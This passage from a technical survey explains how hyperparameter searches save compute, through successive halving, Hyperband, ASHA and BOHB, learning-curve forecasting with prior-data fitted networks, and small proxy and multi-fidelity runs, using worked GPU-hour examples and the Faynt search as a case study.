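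The analysis assumes that every loss settles to a limit and that stopping one run does not affect another. The simple ratio also depends on the even spacing and the $1/t$ envelope. Jamieson and Talwalkar derive this envelope, up to logarithmic factors, for least-squares problems, but nobody has a comparable formula for large neural networks. The algorithm is easy to use because it runs without knowing the envelope, but a user who doesn't know the envelope can't check afterwards whether the budget was enough. Halving is still guaranteed never to do much worse than uniform allocation with the same budget.

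In their experiments, halving reached the same error as uniform allocation more than ten times faster on a kernel classifier with 100 settings, and two to eight times faster on a movie-rating model with 64. These were small models on a 32-core machine. On the classifier, halving was also more than ten times faster than Successive Rejects, which drops one candidate at a time, although the two needed about the same number of training steps. This is probably because, with $n$ candidates, halving measures the loss about $2n$ times in total and Successive Rejects about $n^2/2$ times, and each measurement required running the model on the whole validation set.

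### Hyperband, or not knowing where to put the first rung

A fixed budget can buy many candidates with a very early first rung, or few candidates with a late one. Lisha Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2018), in *Hyperband*, point out that the right choice depends on the envelope and on how the final losses are spread, and the researcher knows neither beforehand. Hyperband deals with this by running several halving schedules, each with a different first rung and a roughly equal budget. With the running example's rungs there are seven:

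| First rung (GPU-hours) | Candidates drawn | GPU-hours if survivors continue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 256 |
| 2 | 38 | 246 |
| 4 | 23 | 240 |
| 8 | 14 | 248 |
| 16 | 10 | 304 |
| 32 | 7 | 320 |
| 64 | 7 | 448 |
| Total | 163 | 2,062 |

The last schedule is plain random search with seven full runs. Together, the schedules use eight times as much compute as the most aggressive one alone, but they also try 99 more candidates. Training all 163 candidates to the end would take 10,432 GPU-hours, so Hyperband reduces compute about fivefold here, compared with sixteenfold for the most aggressive schedule alone. If surviving runs restart, the total rises to 2,948 GPU-hours and the reduction falls to about 3.5-fold.

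Lisha Li and colleagues measured speedups of 6-fold to 70-fold for Hyperband over random search. In tuning eight hyperparameters of a small convolutional network on three image-classification data sets, Hyperband was over 20 times faster than random search, while SMAC with an early-stopping rule was at most 7 times faster. The 70-fold speedup was for a kernel classifier whose training time grew with the square of the amount of data, so a run on a quarter of the data took about a sixteenth of the time. The 6-fold speedup was for a problem with only three hyperparameters, a space small enough for random search to cover well. On a further 117 data sets, Hyperband was not significantly faster than random search. Many of those models trained in seconds, so startup took up much of each run, and random search with twice the budget ranked above every other method.

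There is also an upper limit. If training time grows in proportion to the resource, and $R$ is the length of a full run in units of the shortest one, the most aggressive schedule can beat random search by at most

$$\frac{R}{\lfloor\log_\eta R\rfloor + 1}$$

where the method keeps one candidate in $\eta$ at each rung. With $R = 64$ and $\eta = 2$ this is 9.1, the same as the saving with restarts above. Continuing from checkpoints raises it to 16.

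Lisha Li and colleagues found that the most aggressive schedule on its own beat Hyperband in all but two of their experiments, and they write that in hindsight they should have run only that schedule. They could not have known this in advance, but a team that has searched a similar space before has some idea of which schedules work and can drop the conservative ones.

### Many machines at once

Plain halving has to wait for every run on a rung before it can promote any. Suppose 64 candidates start together on 64 machines, and one of them, a larger model, takes three hours to reach the first rung while the others take one. The other 63 machines each wait two hours, for a total of 126 idle GPU-hours, about half of what the whole search uses.

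ASHA, the asynchronous successive halving algorithm, removes the wait. In *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning* (2018), Liam Li, Jamieson and colleagues propose that whenever a machine becomes free, it continues training a run that is in the top $1/\eta$ of the results so far on its rung. If there is no such run, it starts a new random candidate on the bottom rung. Some promotions are mistakes, because a run in the top half of the first ten results may not be in the top half of all 64. Li and colleagues estimate about $\sqrt{n}$ mistakes on the first rung for $n$ candidates, which is 8 for 64 candidates and 32 for 1,024. In the example, each of the 8 mistakes takes one extra GPU-hour. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) adds that mistakes do little harm because rankings are often fairly consistent from rung to rung, and because each rung's cut-off becomes more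 accurate as results arrive.

In Liam Li and colleagues' tests, ASHA and synchronous halving performed about the same on a single machine, as expected, because ASHA reduces waiting time, not training. With 25 machines, ASHA found a good setting 1.5 times as fast as synchronous halving on one image benchmark. Its lead was larger on a benchmark where full runs took 30 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 27 minutes. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* also reports that ASHA often does much better than synchronous halving.

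The largest test used 500 machines to tune a recurrent language model, and ASHA was about three times faster than Vizier, Google's tuning service. Vizier ran without its early-stopping rule, whose code had a bug at the time, so it trained every candidate to the end. Some candidates also had losses orders of magnitude above the average, which disrupted Vizier's surrogate model even after the researchers capped them. ASHA only ranks runs, so the size of an extreme loss doesn't affect it.

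BOHB (Falkner et al., 2018) keeps Hyperband's schedules but draws candidates from a surrogate model, a close relative of TPE, instead of at random. Short runs supply the surrogate with data quickly. In the running example, the first rung gives 64 results for the compute of one full run. But a surrogate fitted to short runs predicts which candidates do well in short runs, and those may not be the best candidates in full runs.

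In Liam Li and colleagues' tests, the surrogate added little. With one machine, halving with random draws did about as well as BOHB. In a search over image-network designs on 16 machines, the final test errors, averaged over four trials, were 3.24% for ASHA, 3.36% for BOHB and 3.42% for synchronous halving. On the benchmark with uneven training times, BOHB did worse than plain synchronous halving because its surrogate favoured candidates that took longer to train. These tests were run by ASHA's inventors on search spaces where random draws did well, so they are not strong evidence against surrogates in general. In Lisha Li and colleagues' tests, SMAC with early stopping, which uses a surrogate, beat Hyperband on one of three image data sets.

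### How much there is to save

Halving helps most when few candidates are close to the best. If $m$ of the 64 candidates are so close together that only full-length runs can separate them, the budget sufficient for the guarantee is about $12m$ full-length runs, compared with 64 for training everything. That is 24 runs for two such candidates but 72 for six, where the guarantee is no use because training everything takes fewer runs.

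Near ties drive up the budget for halving, but picking the wrong candidate in a near tie does little harm. Lisha Li and colleagues extend the theorem to searches that accept any candidate within a tolerance of the best, where near ties no longer drive up the budget. Searches where small differences matter are still difficult.

Moss, Moore and colleagues (2019), in *FIESTA*, make the same observation about choosing between language-processing models, where usually only a few contenders are near the state of the art. They apply halving to repeats instead of training length. Every model gets a few runs with different seeds and data splits, then the worse half is dropped and the rest get more runs. With eight models and 96 runs, each model gets 4 runs, the best four get 8 more each, and the best two get another 16 each. The last two models end up with 28 runs each, compared with 12 if all eight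 had shared the runs equally. By the formula for seed noise, with the noise of 0.008 seen in the 300-million-weight model, 28 runs can detect a loss difference of about 0.006, while 12 runs can detect only a difference of about 0.009.

If most candidates are bad and easy to spot, one early check may be enough to discard them, instead of seven rungs. Egele, Mohr and colleagues (2024) tested a very simple rule in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness Of Early Discarding After One Epoch*. They drew 200 random candidates, trained each for one epoch (one pass through the data), then trained the best three for the full 100 epochs. This takes 500 epochs, against 20,000 for training all 200 candidates in full. On 17 prediction tasks, they compared the rule with a version of successive halving that decides on one run at a time, and with methods that forecast the learning curve.

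Stopping every run after one epoch usually worked about as well as any other method. Stopping every run after the same number of epochs, chosen to suit the budget, gave the best range of trade-offs between compute and accuracy on all but one task. Halving came second. Egele and colleagues conclude that adjusting the training length to each candidate's results adds little or nothing, and that papers on early stopping should include the one-epoch rule as a baseline.

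In the running example, this rule would train all 64 candidates for 1 GPU-hour each and then train the best three in full from scratch, for a total of 64 + 192 = 256 GPU-hours. Halving with checkpoints uses the same total. After the first rung, halving uses the remaining 192 GPU-hours to train 32 candidates further and narrow them down to one full-scale result, while the one-rung rule uses them to produce three full-scale results.

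This may not carry over to pretraining large models. The networks were small and fully connected. The classification searches drew learning rates from a millionfold range, so many candidates were hopeless from the start, whereas a pretraining team usually searches close to a recipe that already works. None of those searches varied the learning-rate schedule.

### The Faynt search

Janati, Kuzmin and colleagues (2026) give an unusually complete record of such a search in *Faynt*. Faynt is a pair of Transformers, with 10 million and 75 million weights, that learn to play the fighting game *Super Smash Bros. Melee* by predicting human players' next controller input. For the larger model, they varied three settings around tuned values: the learning rate of Muon (the optimizer for the large weight matrices), the learning rate for all other weights, and the weight decay, which pulls weights towards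 zero. They started with 16 combinations of these settings and halved the number to 8, 4, 2 and 1.

| Recipe, relative to the center | Rung 1 | Rung 2 | Rung 3 | Rung 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon rate × 0.5 | 0.8193 (4th) | 0.8013 (1st) | 0.7862 (1st) | 0.7821 (1st) |
| All three × 0.71 | 0.8194 (5th) | 0.8017 (3rd) | 0.7866 (2nd) | 0.7831 (2nd) |
| Muon rate and decay × 0.71, other rate × 1.41 | 0.8181 (2nd) | 0.8017 (4th) | 0.7867 (3rd) | stopped |
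| Weight decay × 0.5 | 0.8180 (1st) | 0.8015 (2nd) | 0.7867 (4th) | stopped |
| Other rate × 2 | 0.8191 (3rd) | 0.8051 (7th) | stopped | |

The eventual winner ranked fourth at the first rung and the runner-up ranked fifth, so a rule that ran only the top three to completion after that rung would have dropped both. The loss would have been small, since the winner led the first-rung leader by only 0.0005 at the third rung. That gap may be noise, because each recipe had only one seed.

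The search processed 15.3 billion training targets (predicted inputs). Training all 16 recipes to the fifth rung would have taken 39.5 billion, 2.6 times as many. Janati and colleagues added the same amount of training at each rung instead of doubling it, so the first rung took more than half the compute. Doubling the amount at each rung would have let the finalists train for longer with the same total compute.

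The search for the 10-million-weight model went less well. It started with eight recipes, and at the third rung the losses of the last two differed by 0.000026, less than the shift of about 0.00003 that re-evaluating identical weights could cause. Halving kept the recipe with lower weight decay, whose loss then jumped from 0.80 to 0.99. Janati and colleagues restarted both finalists from the beginning. The two stayed within 0.0005 of each other through 8 billion targets, after which the lower-decay recipe diverged again. The other, which halving had rejected, stayed stable past 10 billion, so they chose it. Keeping both finalists when their losses differ by less than the noise would guard against this mistake and take little extra compute.

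### Slow starters and the learning-rate schedule

Halving fails outright when the best candidate starts slowly. Take two candidates whose losses after $t$ GPU-hours are

$$A:\; 2.50 + \frac{0.40}{\sqrt{t}}, \qquad B:\; 2.56 + \frac{0.20}{\sqrt{t}}$$

At the first rung, after 1 GPU-hour, A has a loss of 2.90 and B has 2.76. B is still ahead at 8 GPU-hours, but the curves cross at about 11, and at 64 A has the lower loss, 2.55 against 2.585. If 32 other candidates have curves like B's, A is eliminated at the first rung. The envelope argument doesn't prevent this. The limits of the two curves differ by 0.06, so A's loss would have to come within 0.03 of its limit, which takes about 178 GPU-hours, longer than the full run.

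Researchers call this short-horizon bias. Egele and colleagues say it is unclear how often learning curves cross in general. Their result suggests that crossing seldom matters much on small networks, but the learning-rate schedule in modern pretraining can make curves cross. Most recipes raise the learning rate during a short warmup and then lower it gradually until the end, and much of the final improvement happens while the rate is falling. In Faynt's later supervised training, for instance, both models got worse after the warmup and improved during the final decay. A candidate with a high peak rate can therefore look poor until the decay begins and then overtake the others.

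Keeping the full run's schedule lets survivors continue from their checkpoints, but every comparison then happens before the learning rate has finished decaying. If the warmup is 1% of a 64-GPU-hour run, it takes up 0.64 of the first GPU-hour, so the first rung mostly compares warmups. With the schedule that Janati and colleagues used, the learning rate at the last comparison, at 32 GPU-hours, would still be at 56% of its peak. In their own search, the fifth rung came only 10% of the way through the planned run, when the rate was still at 98% of its peak. Both models later diverged with the rate near its peak, which suggests that the search was selecting for low loss at a high learning rate and could not test whether a recipe would stay stable at that rate.

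The alternative is to give each rung its own complete short schedule, with a warmup and a full decay, so that every comparison is between finished small runs. But a survivor whose learning rate has already decayed has to restart, so the search takes 448 GPU-hours instead of 256. Even then, some settings have different best values for short and long runs. For example, Lisha Li and colleagues note that the trees in a random forest should grow deeper with more data. They recommend rewriting such settings so that they don't depend on length, as they did by dividing a penalty term by the size of the training set.

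A later first rung also makes slow starters less likely to be cut. If the first rung in the search above were at 16 GPU-hours, A would already be ahead of B, but the 64 candidates would use 1,024 GPU-hours before the first cut. Forecasting each run's final loss, instead of ranking runs by their current loss, can keep A without using that much compute.

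## Predicting the end of a run from its beginning

Ranking runs at a rung uses only each run's current loss, while a forecast extrapolates the whole learning curve so far to the end of training. A run with a high loss that is still falling quickly can therefore rank above one with a lower loss that has nearly levelled off. Forecasting methods also estimate the uncertainty of each prediction, so a search can drop a run only when its chance of finishing best is small, and keep training it when there is too little evidence to tell.

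### A forecast by hand

Loss often falls roughly as a power of training time:

$$L(t) = L_\infty + a\,t^{-b}$$

Here $L_\infty$ is the loss after unlimited training, $a$ sets how much loss training can remove, and $b$ sets how fast the loss falls. Suppose a run has losses of 3.2, 2.6 and 2.3 after 1, 4 and 16 GPU-hours. The first quadrupling of training time removed 0.6 and the next removed 0.3. Under a power law each quadrupling multiplies the drop by $4^{-b}$, so $4^{-b} = 0.5$ and $b = 0.5$. The first drop is $a(1 - 0.5) = 0.6$, so $a = 1.2$ and $L_\infty = 3.2 - 1.2 = 2.0$. The forecast loss at 64 GPU-hours is $2.0 + 1.2/8 = 2.15$.

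Now suppose the validation set is small, and noise makes the last measurement 2.31 instead of 2.30. The second drop shrinks to 0.29, $b$ rises to 0.52, and the forecast moves to 2.17. An error of 0.01 in the measurement has become an error of 0.02 in the forecast and 0.04 in the estimate of $L_\infty$.

Measurement errors distort a forecast more when the measurements lie close together. In the example from the end of the last section, the slow starter A still has a higher loss than its rival B after 8 GPU-hours, 2.641 against 2.631. A power law through the losses at 2, 4 and 8 GPU-hours forecasts final losses of 2.55 for A and 2.585 for B, so a search that used these forecasts would keep A. But if A's last measurement were 0.01 too high, its forecast would rise to 2.596, and the search would keep B instead.

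Fitting hundreds of measurements instead of three averages out much of this noise, but it can't correct a wrong choice of curve. An exponential, $L_\infty + a e^{-ct}$, also passes through 3.2, 2.6 and 2.3, but it flattens by 16 GPU-hours, so its forecast for 64 GPU-hours is 2.30 instead of 2.15.

### Mixing several curve families

In 2015, Domhan, Springenberg and Hutter avoided choosing a single family of curves by modelling a learning curve as a weighted sum of 11 families plus random noise. They used Markov chain Monte Carlo to sample many settings of the weights and parameters, favouring those that fit the part of the run's curve already seen. Each setting extends the curve differently, so together they give a probability distribution for every later step, and its spread shows the uncertainty. The method needs only the partial curve of one run. They stopped a run when its chance of beating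 the best result so far fell below 5%.

Adriaensen, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bayesian Learning Curve Extrapolation using Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, timed the sampling at 54 seconds per forecast with Domhan's settings and 103 seconds with the most accurate ones. That delay hardly matters for a 64-GPU-hour run, but it does matter for a search that updates its forecasts every few seconds of training. They also point out that the original assumptions assign almost all the probability to impossible curves, such as accuracies above 100%.

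Later methods added the hyperparameters as an input. Klein and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network to predict the parameters of a candidate's learning curve from its hyperparameters, which gives a forecast even for a candidate that hasn't started training. DyHPO (2022) uses a Gaussian process on features learned by a neural network, and DPL (2023) uses an ensemble of five networks that each output a power law. All three need refitting during the search as new results arrive.

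### Forecasting in one pass

Adriaensen and colleagues moved the work to before the search. Their LC-PFN is a prior-data fitted network, a Transformer that learns to forecast from artificial data. Its training repeats one exercise:

1. Draw a random curve by mixing a power law, a stretched exponential and a logarithmic curve, and add noise.
2. Cut it at a random point and give the network only the part before the cut.
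3. Score the network by the probability it assigned to the true values after the cut, and adjust its weights.

Müller and colleagues proved in 2022 that this training pushes the network towards the exact Bayesian forecast for curves of the kind it is trained on. Training on 10 million artificial curves took about eight hours on one GPU, and the network's weights stay fixed afterwards. Given a new partial curve, the network outputs a distribution over 1,000 possible values for each later step.

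When 10% of each artificial curve was visible, a small LC-PFN predicted the rest slightly more accurately than the best Monte Carlo setting and took 0.006 seconds instead of 103. The largest and most accurate LC-PFN took 0.05 seconds. On 20,000 real learning curves, Monte Carlo with the same assumptions never clearly outperformed LC-PFN.

Adriaensen and colleagues then used Domhan's 5% rule to stop weak runs on 53 tasks, each with a budget equal to 20 full runs. Compared with training every run to the end, the rule reached the same quality 2 to 6 times faster on 45 tasks and 1 to 2 times faster on five. It failed on the other three, all from NAS-Bench-201, a benchmark of image networks.

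Training every run to the end is an easy baseline to beat, though. In tests by Egele and colleagues, neither LC-PFN nor a fitted curve family added much to the fixed-epoch rule. Older work has found similar results. According to *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025), fitted curves often fail to beat simply picking the candidate with the best last measurement.

Egele and colleagues also mention a cautious alternative, which discards a run only when the straight line through the last two points of its loss curve ends above the best known loss. This never discards the best run if the curves are convex, meaning that improvement keeps slowing, because a convex curve can't later fall below that line. In the example worked by hand, the line through 2.6 and 2.3 reaches 1.1 at 64 GPU-hours, which is too low to rule anything out. The method becomes useful only late in a run, and Egele and colleagues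 note that the training curves of neural networks are usually not convex.

### Freezing and thawing runs

Early stopping discards a run for good, so a wrong early forecast is final. In 2014 Swersky, Snoek and Adams proposed freeze-thaw Bayesian optimization, which only pauses runs:

1. Start a random candidate, train it for one step (an epoch, for instance), save a checkpoint and record the result.
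2. Forecast the rest of the curve for every paused candidate, and the whole curve for candidates that have not started.
3. Use an acquisition function to choose one candidate, and start or resume it for one step.
4. Save its checkpoint, add the new result to the data and return to step 2.

The search would keep a checkpoint of the slow starter A at 8 GPU-hours and could resume training it once the other curves had flattened. This requires storing a checkpoint for every candidate and making new forecasts after every step. The original version used a Gaussian process that assumed exponential decay, and exact calculations became unmanageable because every point on every curve counted as an observation.

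Rakotoarison, Adriaensen and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization for Hyperparameter Optimization*, replaced that model with a prior-data fitted network called FT-PFN. It takes the hyperparameters and partial curves of all the candidates so far and outputs a distribution for any candidate at any later step. FT-PFN is trained on artificial tasks, and in each one a randomly initialised neural network turns hyperparameters into curves, so that similar settings get similar curves. The forecasting is "in-context" because new results enter as input while FT-PFN's weights stay fixed.

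They compared the forecasts on three collections of recorded runs: LCBench (small networks on tabular data), Taskset (mostly text models) and PD1 (larger networks, including Transformers). The table gives the typical error with 1,000 observations as input, as the square root of the median squared error, on a scale where performance runs from 0 to 1:

| Method | LCBench | Taskset | PD1 | Seconds to fit and forecast |
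|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPL | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 42 |
| DyHPO | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 60 |
| FT-PFN | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.7 |

FT-PFN is the most accurate or ties for it, and it is 60 to 80 times faster. But an error of 0.15 on the larger networks is small enough only to separate a good learning rate from a very bad one, and far too large to rank candidates that differ by a percentage point. A version without the hyperparameters did about as well on PD1, so most of the information there came from the curves. The methods differed more in their uncertainties than in their errors. DPL's predictions were often wrong with high confidence, which is dangerous in a search that uses confidence to decide what to train.

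The full method, ifBO, resumes the candidate with the highest probability of exceeding a target after a certain number of further steps, drawing both the target and the number of steps at random each time. If the best accuracy so far is 0.90, the target lies between 0.90001 and 0.91, and the number of steps ranges from one to a full run. This mixes safe, short-term choices with longer-term ones. Choosing by expected improvement instead was among the worst options with FT-PFN. Rakotoarison and colleagues suspect that FT-PFN's wide uncertainties make the least-known candidates look attractive, so a small budget is used up on exploration.

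With 1,000 training steps, equal to 20 full runs on LCBench and Taskset, ifBO had the best average rank on all three collections. All the recent freeze-thaw methods beat Hyperband, ASHA and random search at that budget. If a full run takes 64 GPU-hours, 20 full runs take 1,280 GPU-hours, five times what halving uses on 64 candidates. The tests used tables of results from runs that others had already trained, so they left out the time to save and load checkpoints. Rakotoarison and colleagues say that reaching the efficiency needed for language-model pretraining remains a challenge.

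### ICICLE

FT-PFN accepts at most ten hyperparameters because its input layer has ten fixed slots. *ICICLE* (Fredsgaard, Andersen and Schmidt, 2026) removes that limit by encoding each hyperparameter separately with shared weights and pooling the results. It has the same kinds of input and output as FT-PFN, but 1.28 million weights instead of 14.7 million. Its artificial curves are also rougher, because some hyperparameters are unordered choices, the noise includes occasional large outliers, and some runs crash partway through and may recover.

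Searches with ICICLE and FT-PFN did about equally well on LCBench, PD1 and Taskset. The new test compared ICICLE with Quick-Tune on 86 tasks of adapting pretrained models, with 33 hyperparameters. Quick-Tune had trained on related tasks from the same benchmark, while ICICLE had not. Average normalized regret, the remaining gap to the best recorded result as a share of the whole range, was 0.103 for ICICLE and 0.133 for Quick-Tune, with a 95% interval of 0.006 to 0.056 for the difference. Most of the advantage came from the tasks with the longest budget, 16 hours. The forecasts took at most three seconds per search when Fredsgaard and colleagues ran many searches in one batch.

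These results are for whole searches, so they don't show how accurate the individual forecasts were. A slimmed-down FT-PFN with 33 input slots did about as well on the 86 tasks after training on ICICLE's artificial curves. The more realistic curves may therefore matter more on those tasks than the new encoder.

### Deciding when to stop the whole search

A search that forecasts every run can also forecast whether going on is worthwhile. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Freeze-thaw Bayesian Optimization for Efficient Hyperparameter Tuning*, ask the user for a utility function that subtracts compute from performance:

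$$U = y - \alpha \left(\frac{b}{B}\right)^c$$

Here $y$ is the best accuracy so far, $b$ the number of training steps the search has used, and $B$ the most it may use. The user sets $\alpha$ and $c$. With $B = 300$, $\alpha = 1/8$ and $c = 1$, a gain of one percentage point is worth 24 steps. If the user can't choose values for $\alpha$ and $c$, the method can estimate them from answers to questions such as "would you rather have 80% after 100 steps or 81% after 160?" In simulations, about 30 answers were enough.

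At each step the method, CFBO, picks the candidate with the highest expected gain in utility, considering every possible length for its continuation. It measures the gain from the current utility rather than the best so far, because spent compute can't be recovered.

The search stops when utility has fallen below its peak by more than a threshold. The rule measures the fall as a share of the range between that peak and the utility of a search that spends the whole budget without improving on its first result. The threshold rises with the forecast probability that the chosen candidate will still raise utility. Suppose accuracy was 0.30 after the first step, 0.80 after 100 steps and 0.81 after 160. If utility peaked at step 100, it has fallen from 0.758 to 0.743, which is 2.6% of the range. If the forecast probability of a further gain is 50%, the threshold is 20%, so the search continues.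 With the settings that Lee and colleagues use, it would stop once that probability dropped to about 6%.

They added CFBO's parts one at a time on PD1 with $\alpha = 1/8$ and measured normalized regret in utility. The starting version, with ifBO's forecasts and choices and a fixed 20% stopping threshold, ended at 0.098. Training the forecaster on real curves from other tasks lowered this to 0.094, choosing candidates by utility to 0.069, and the adjustable threshold to 0.011. Two-thirds of the improvement came from stopping at a better time. The fixed threshold may be a weak baseline, since it was the same for every value of $\alpha$. When compute had little weight in the utility, CFBO had trouble stopping near the best point, although it still beat the other methods.

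Each decision took between 0.2 and 1.5 seconds, compared with about 90 seconds for one epoch of a standard image network. The method needs a list of candidates fixed in advance and finished learning curves from similar tasks to train the forecaster.

### How often learning curves cross

Forecasting has an advantage over ranking only if curves cross. The largest public source of evidence on curve shapes is the Learning Curves Database (LCDB). Its curves plot error against the amount of training data, not training time, and cover mostly classical algorithms on tabular data. "LCDB 1.0" (2022) concluded that the large majority of curves were well-behaved, meaning that error falls steadily and by less and less.

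Yan and colleagues rebuilt the database with 265 data sets, 28 algorithms and four times as many points per curve. They counted a curve as ill-behaved only if a statistical test, corrected for the number of comparisons, rejected steady or slowing improvement. About 14% of the curves were ill-behaved, compared with 8% in the old database under the same test. The share was 2% for gradient boosting, 28% for small neural networks and 58% for one type of support vector machine. Standardizing the inputs lowered the share for neural networks to 17%. Some of the neural networks' error peaks occurred because the software left one or two examples in the last batch at certain data sizes. Fitted curve families had typical squared errors more than ten times larger on curves where more data sometimes made performance worse.

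Curves can cross even when both are well-behaved, as A and B do, and ill-behaved curves don't always cross. How often curves cross depends heavily on which algorithms are compared, so Yan and colleagues computed the crossing rate for every pair. They then ran successive halving on five algorithms whose curves rarely cross and on five whose curves often do. It almost always picked the best or second-best algorithm when crossings were rare. When crossings were common and the first rung was at 16 training examples, it missed both in about 80% of cases, which is worse than picking one of the five at random (60%). Starting at 59 examples narrowed the gap between the groups.

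There is less data on large Transformers. In the Faynt search, five of the ten pairs of recipes from the earlier table swapped order between the first two rungs. Most of those recipes were within 0.0004 of each other by the second rung, so many of the swaps made almost no difference.

### Where forecasts break

A forecast can only continue a curve in ways that its model allows. The three tasks where LC-PFN failed have curves with an inflection point, where slowing improvement speeds up again. The artificial curves it was trained on included none with this shape. Popular rules that stop a run after several epochs without improvement also failed on these tasks.

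**Late learning-rate decay** can produce the same shape. Suppose the run in the worked example keeps a constant learning rate for 50 GPU-hours, and the decay after that lowers the loss by a further 0.10. The forecast of 2.15 is then 0.10 too high. If every candidate gains the same 0.10, their ranking doesn't change. But the forecast undervalues candidates with a high peak learning rate, just as a rung does. Finished runs with the same schedule can help a forecaster that takes other curves as input. FT-PFN may still underestimate the late gain, because the breaks in its artificial curves lead only to stagnation or divergence.

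Warmup distorts the start of the loss curve. If the learning rate is still rising at 1 GPU-hour and the loss is 3.4 instead of 3.2, the forecast shifts from 2.15 to 2.19. Leaving the warmup out of the fit avoids this, but it also removes the steepest part of the curve, which helps most in estimating $b$.

**Loss spikes** distort the forecast more when they hit the latest measurement. For example, a reading of 2.4 instead of 2.3 at 16 GPU-hours moves the forecast to 2.33. Such an outlier is nearly impossible under normally distributed noise, so models that assume this noise bend the curve toward the outlier. ICICLE was trained on curves whose noise includes outliers, which should make it less sensitive to a single spike. A recipe that diverges late, as one Faynt finalist did, may show no sign of this in its early loss. ICICLE's training also included such crashes, so it can learn from other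 candidates that crashed, but only after some have crashed.

**Sudden late generalization**, or "grokking", is the hardest case to predict. A network fits its training data early, shows little progress on new data for a long time, and then improves abruptly. Any sensible forecast made during that plateau would miss the later improvement. Yan and colleagues found a few similar jumps in their small neural networks as the amount of data grew, and scaling the inputs removed them.

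Reinforcement learning curves are noisy, and a policy can collapse after doing well. Fredsgaard and colleagues tested ICICLE on 42 reinforcement learning tasks, but with curves averaged over ten seeds, which cuts independent noise about threefold. A team that trains each candidate once would have to forecast from much noisier curves, and the averaged curves can't be used to measure how well that would work.

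## Testing ideas on small models and short runs

A forecast still requires training the full-size model for a while. Teams often save more compute by training a smaller model to the end, or the same model on fewer tokens, and using that run's result in place of the full-scale run's. Researchers call such a run a proxy. Unlike a run stopped at a rung, a proxy completes its learning rate warmup and decay, but over fewer steps. Hugging Face's 1-billion-weight tests were proxies for its 3-billion-weight model.

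### Ways to shrink a run

The compute for training a Transformer is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens. Both dimensions of the weight matrices grow with width (the number of values that represent each token), so halving the width leaves about a quarter of the weights. Halving the depth (the number of layers) leaves half of them. A model with half the width and half the depth, trained on an eighth of the tokens, takes about 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/8 = 1/64 of the compute.

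When the data set is small and training passes over it many times, researchers can make fewer passes or train on part of the data. *Multi-objective Hyperparameter Optimization with Expert Priors* (2025) gives the example of training for 15 epochs instead of 100.

Evaluations can also use fewer questions, but the scores become noisier. A model that answers 70% of questions correctly has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points on the 14,042 test questions of MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, but 4.6 points on a random 100 of them. Some methods try to predict the full benchmark score from a small subset of questions. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) cites recent evidence that these predictions fail for the best-performing models, which are the ones a search is meant to find.

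In the running example, suppose each of the 64 candidates gets a proxy that takes 1 GPU-hour instead of 64. The proxies take 64 GPU-hours, and full-scale runs of the four they rank highest take 256. The total is 320 GPU-hours instead of 4,096, which is 12.8 times less, but the search finds the best candidate only if it is among those four. If the proxies ranked candidates no better than chance, that would happen one time in 16.

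The four finalists use 80% of that budget, so shrinking the proxies would save little. Enlarging them may be worthwhile, because 64 proxies of 4 GPU-hours and a single finalist also come to 320 GPU-hours. This split is better only if the larger proxies are reliable enough to pick the winner rather than just a shortlist.

### Choosing the candidate and the fidelity together

The two-stage plan fixes in advance which runs are small and which are full-scale. Multi-fidelity search decides this as results arrive. Its surrogate model learns from small and full-scale runs together, using many small runs to find the overall trend and a few full-scale runs to correct it. According to the review *Multi-fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2023), one of the most popular surrogates of this kind is the auto-regressive model:

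$$f_{\text{full}}(x) = \beta\, f_{\text{proxy}}(x) + \delta(x)$$

Here $\beta$ is a constant and $\delta$ is a correction that can differ between candidates, usually modeled as a separate Gaussian process. Suppose two candidates have proxy losses of 3.10 and 2.95 and full-scale losses of 2.60 and 2.50. The slope $\beta$ is then about 0.67, and a third candidate with a proxy loss of 2.92 should reach 2.48 at full scale. If that candidate has a high learning rate and its full-scale loss turns out to be 2.55, the model raises $\delta$ by 0.07 for that candidate and by nearly as much for candidates with similar learning rates. It now predicts higher losses for other candidates with high learning rates, although none of them has run at full scale. Another design treats fidelity as an input alongside the hyperparameters, so that the kernel also describes how similar runs of different sizes are.

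The acquisition function then picks both a candidate and a fidelity. *Leveraging Trust for Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Fidelity Optimization* (2021) describes a common rule, which Fabolas uses, that ranks runs by expected information per GPU-hour. Suppose a candidate's full-scale loss is uncertain by 0.10, and proxy losses have a correlation of 0.8 with full-scale losses. A proxy run that takes 1 GPU-hour removes 64% of the variance, which is 0.74 bits of information. A full-scale run with a seed noise of 0.008 gives 3.65 bits in 64 GPU-hours, or 0.06 bits per GPU-hour, so the proxy gives about 13 times as much information per GPU-hour.

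However, the proxy leaves an uncertainty of 0.06. If this comes from the difference in scale rather than noise, a second proxy run of the same candidate won't reduce it, and only a larger run will help. This is why multi-fidelity searches tend to start with small runs and move to full-scale ones later, a pattern that *Combining Multi-Fidelity Modelling and Asynchronous Batch Bayesian Optimization* (2022) attributes to all such methods.

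*Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called JF-HPO to tune six hyperparameters of reinforcement learning on language models. JF-HPO varies the number of training steps and replaces the target model with a smaller one from the same family. It ranks choices by expected improvement divided by expected time. It also resumes runs from checkpoints and stops a run if its reward collapses or the model drifts too quickly from its starting point. Trials ran up to 14.9 times faster than with existing methods. In the same total time, average accuracy over four tasks was 1.2 to 1.5 points higher than with BOHB and 2.1 to 8.2 points higher than with random search.

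Checkpoint reuse contributed more to accuracy than the small model did. On a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy was 88.2% with the full method, 86.9% without the small model, and 84.8% without checkpoint reuse. The 1.3-point drop from removing the small model is about the size of the noise in a test with roughly 1,320 questions.

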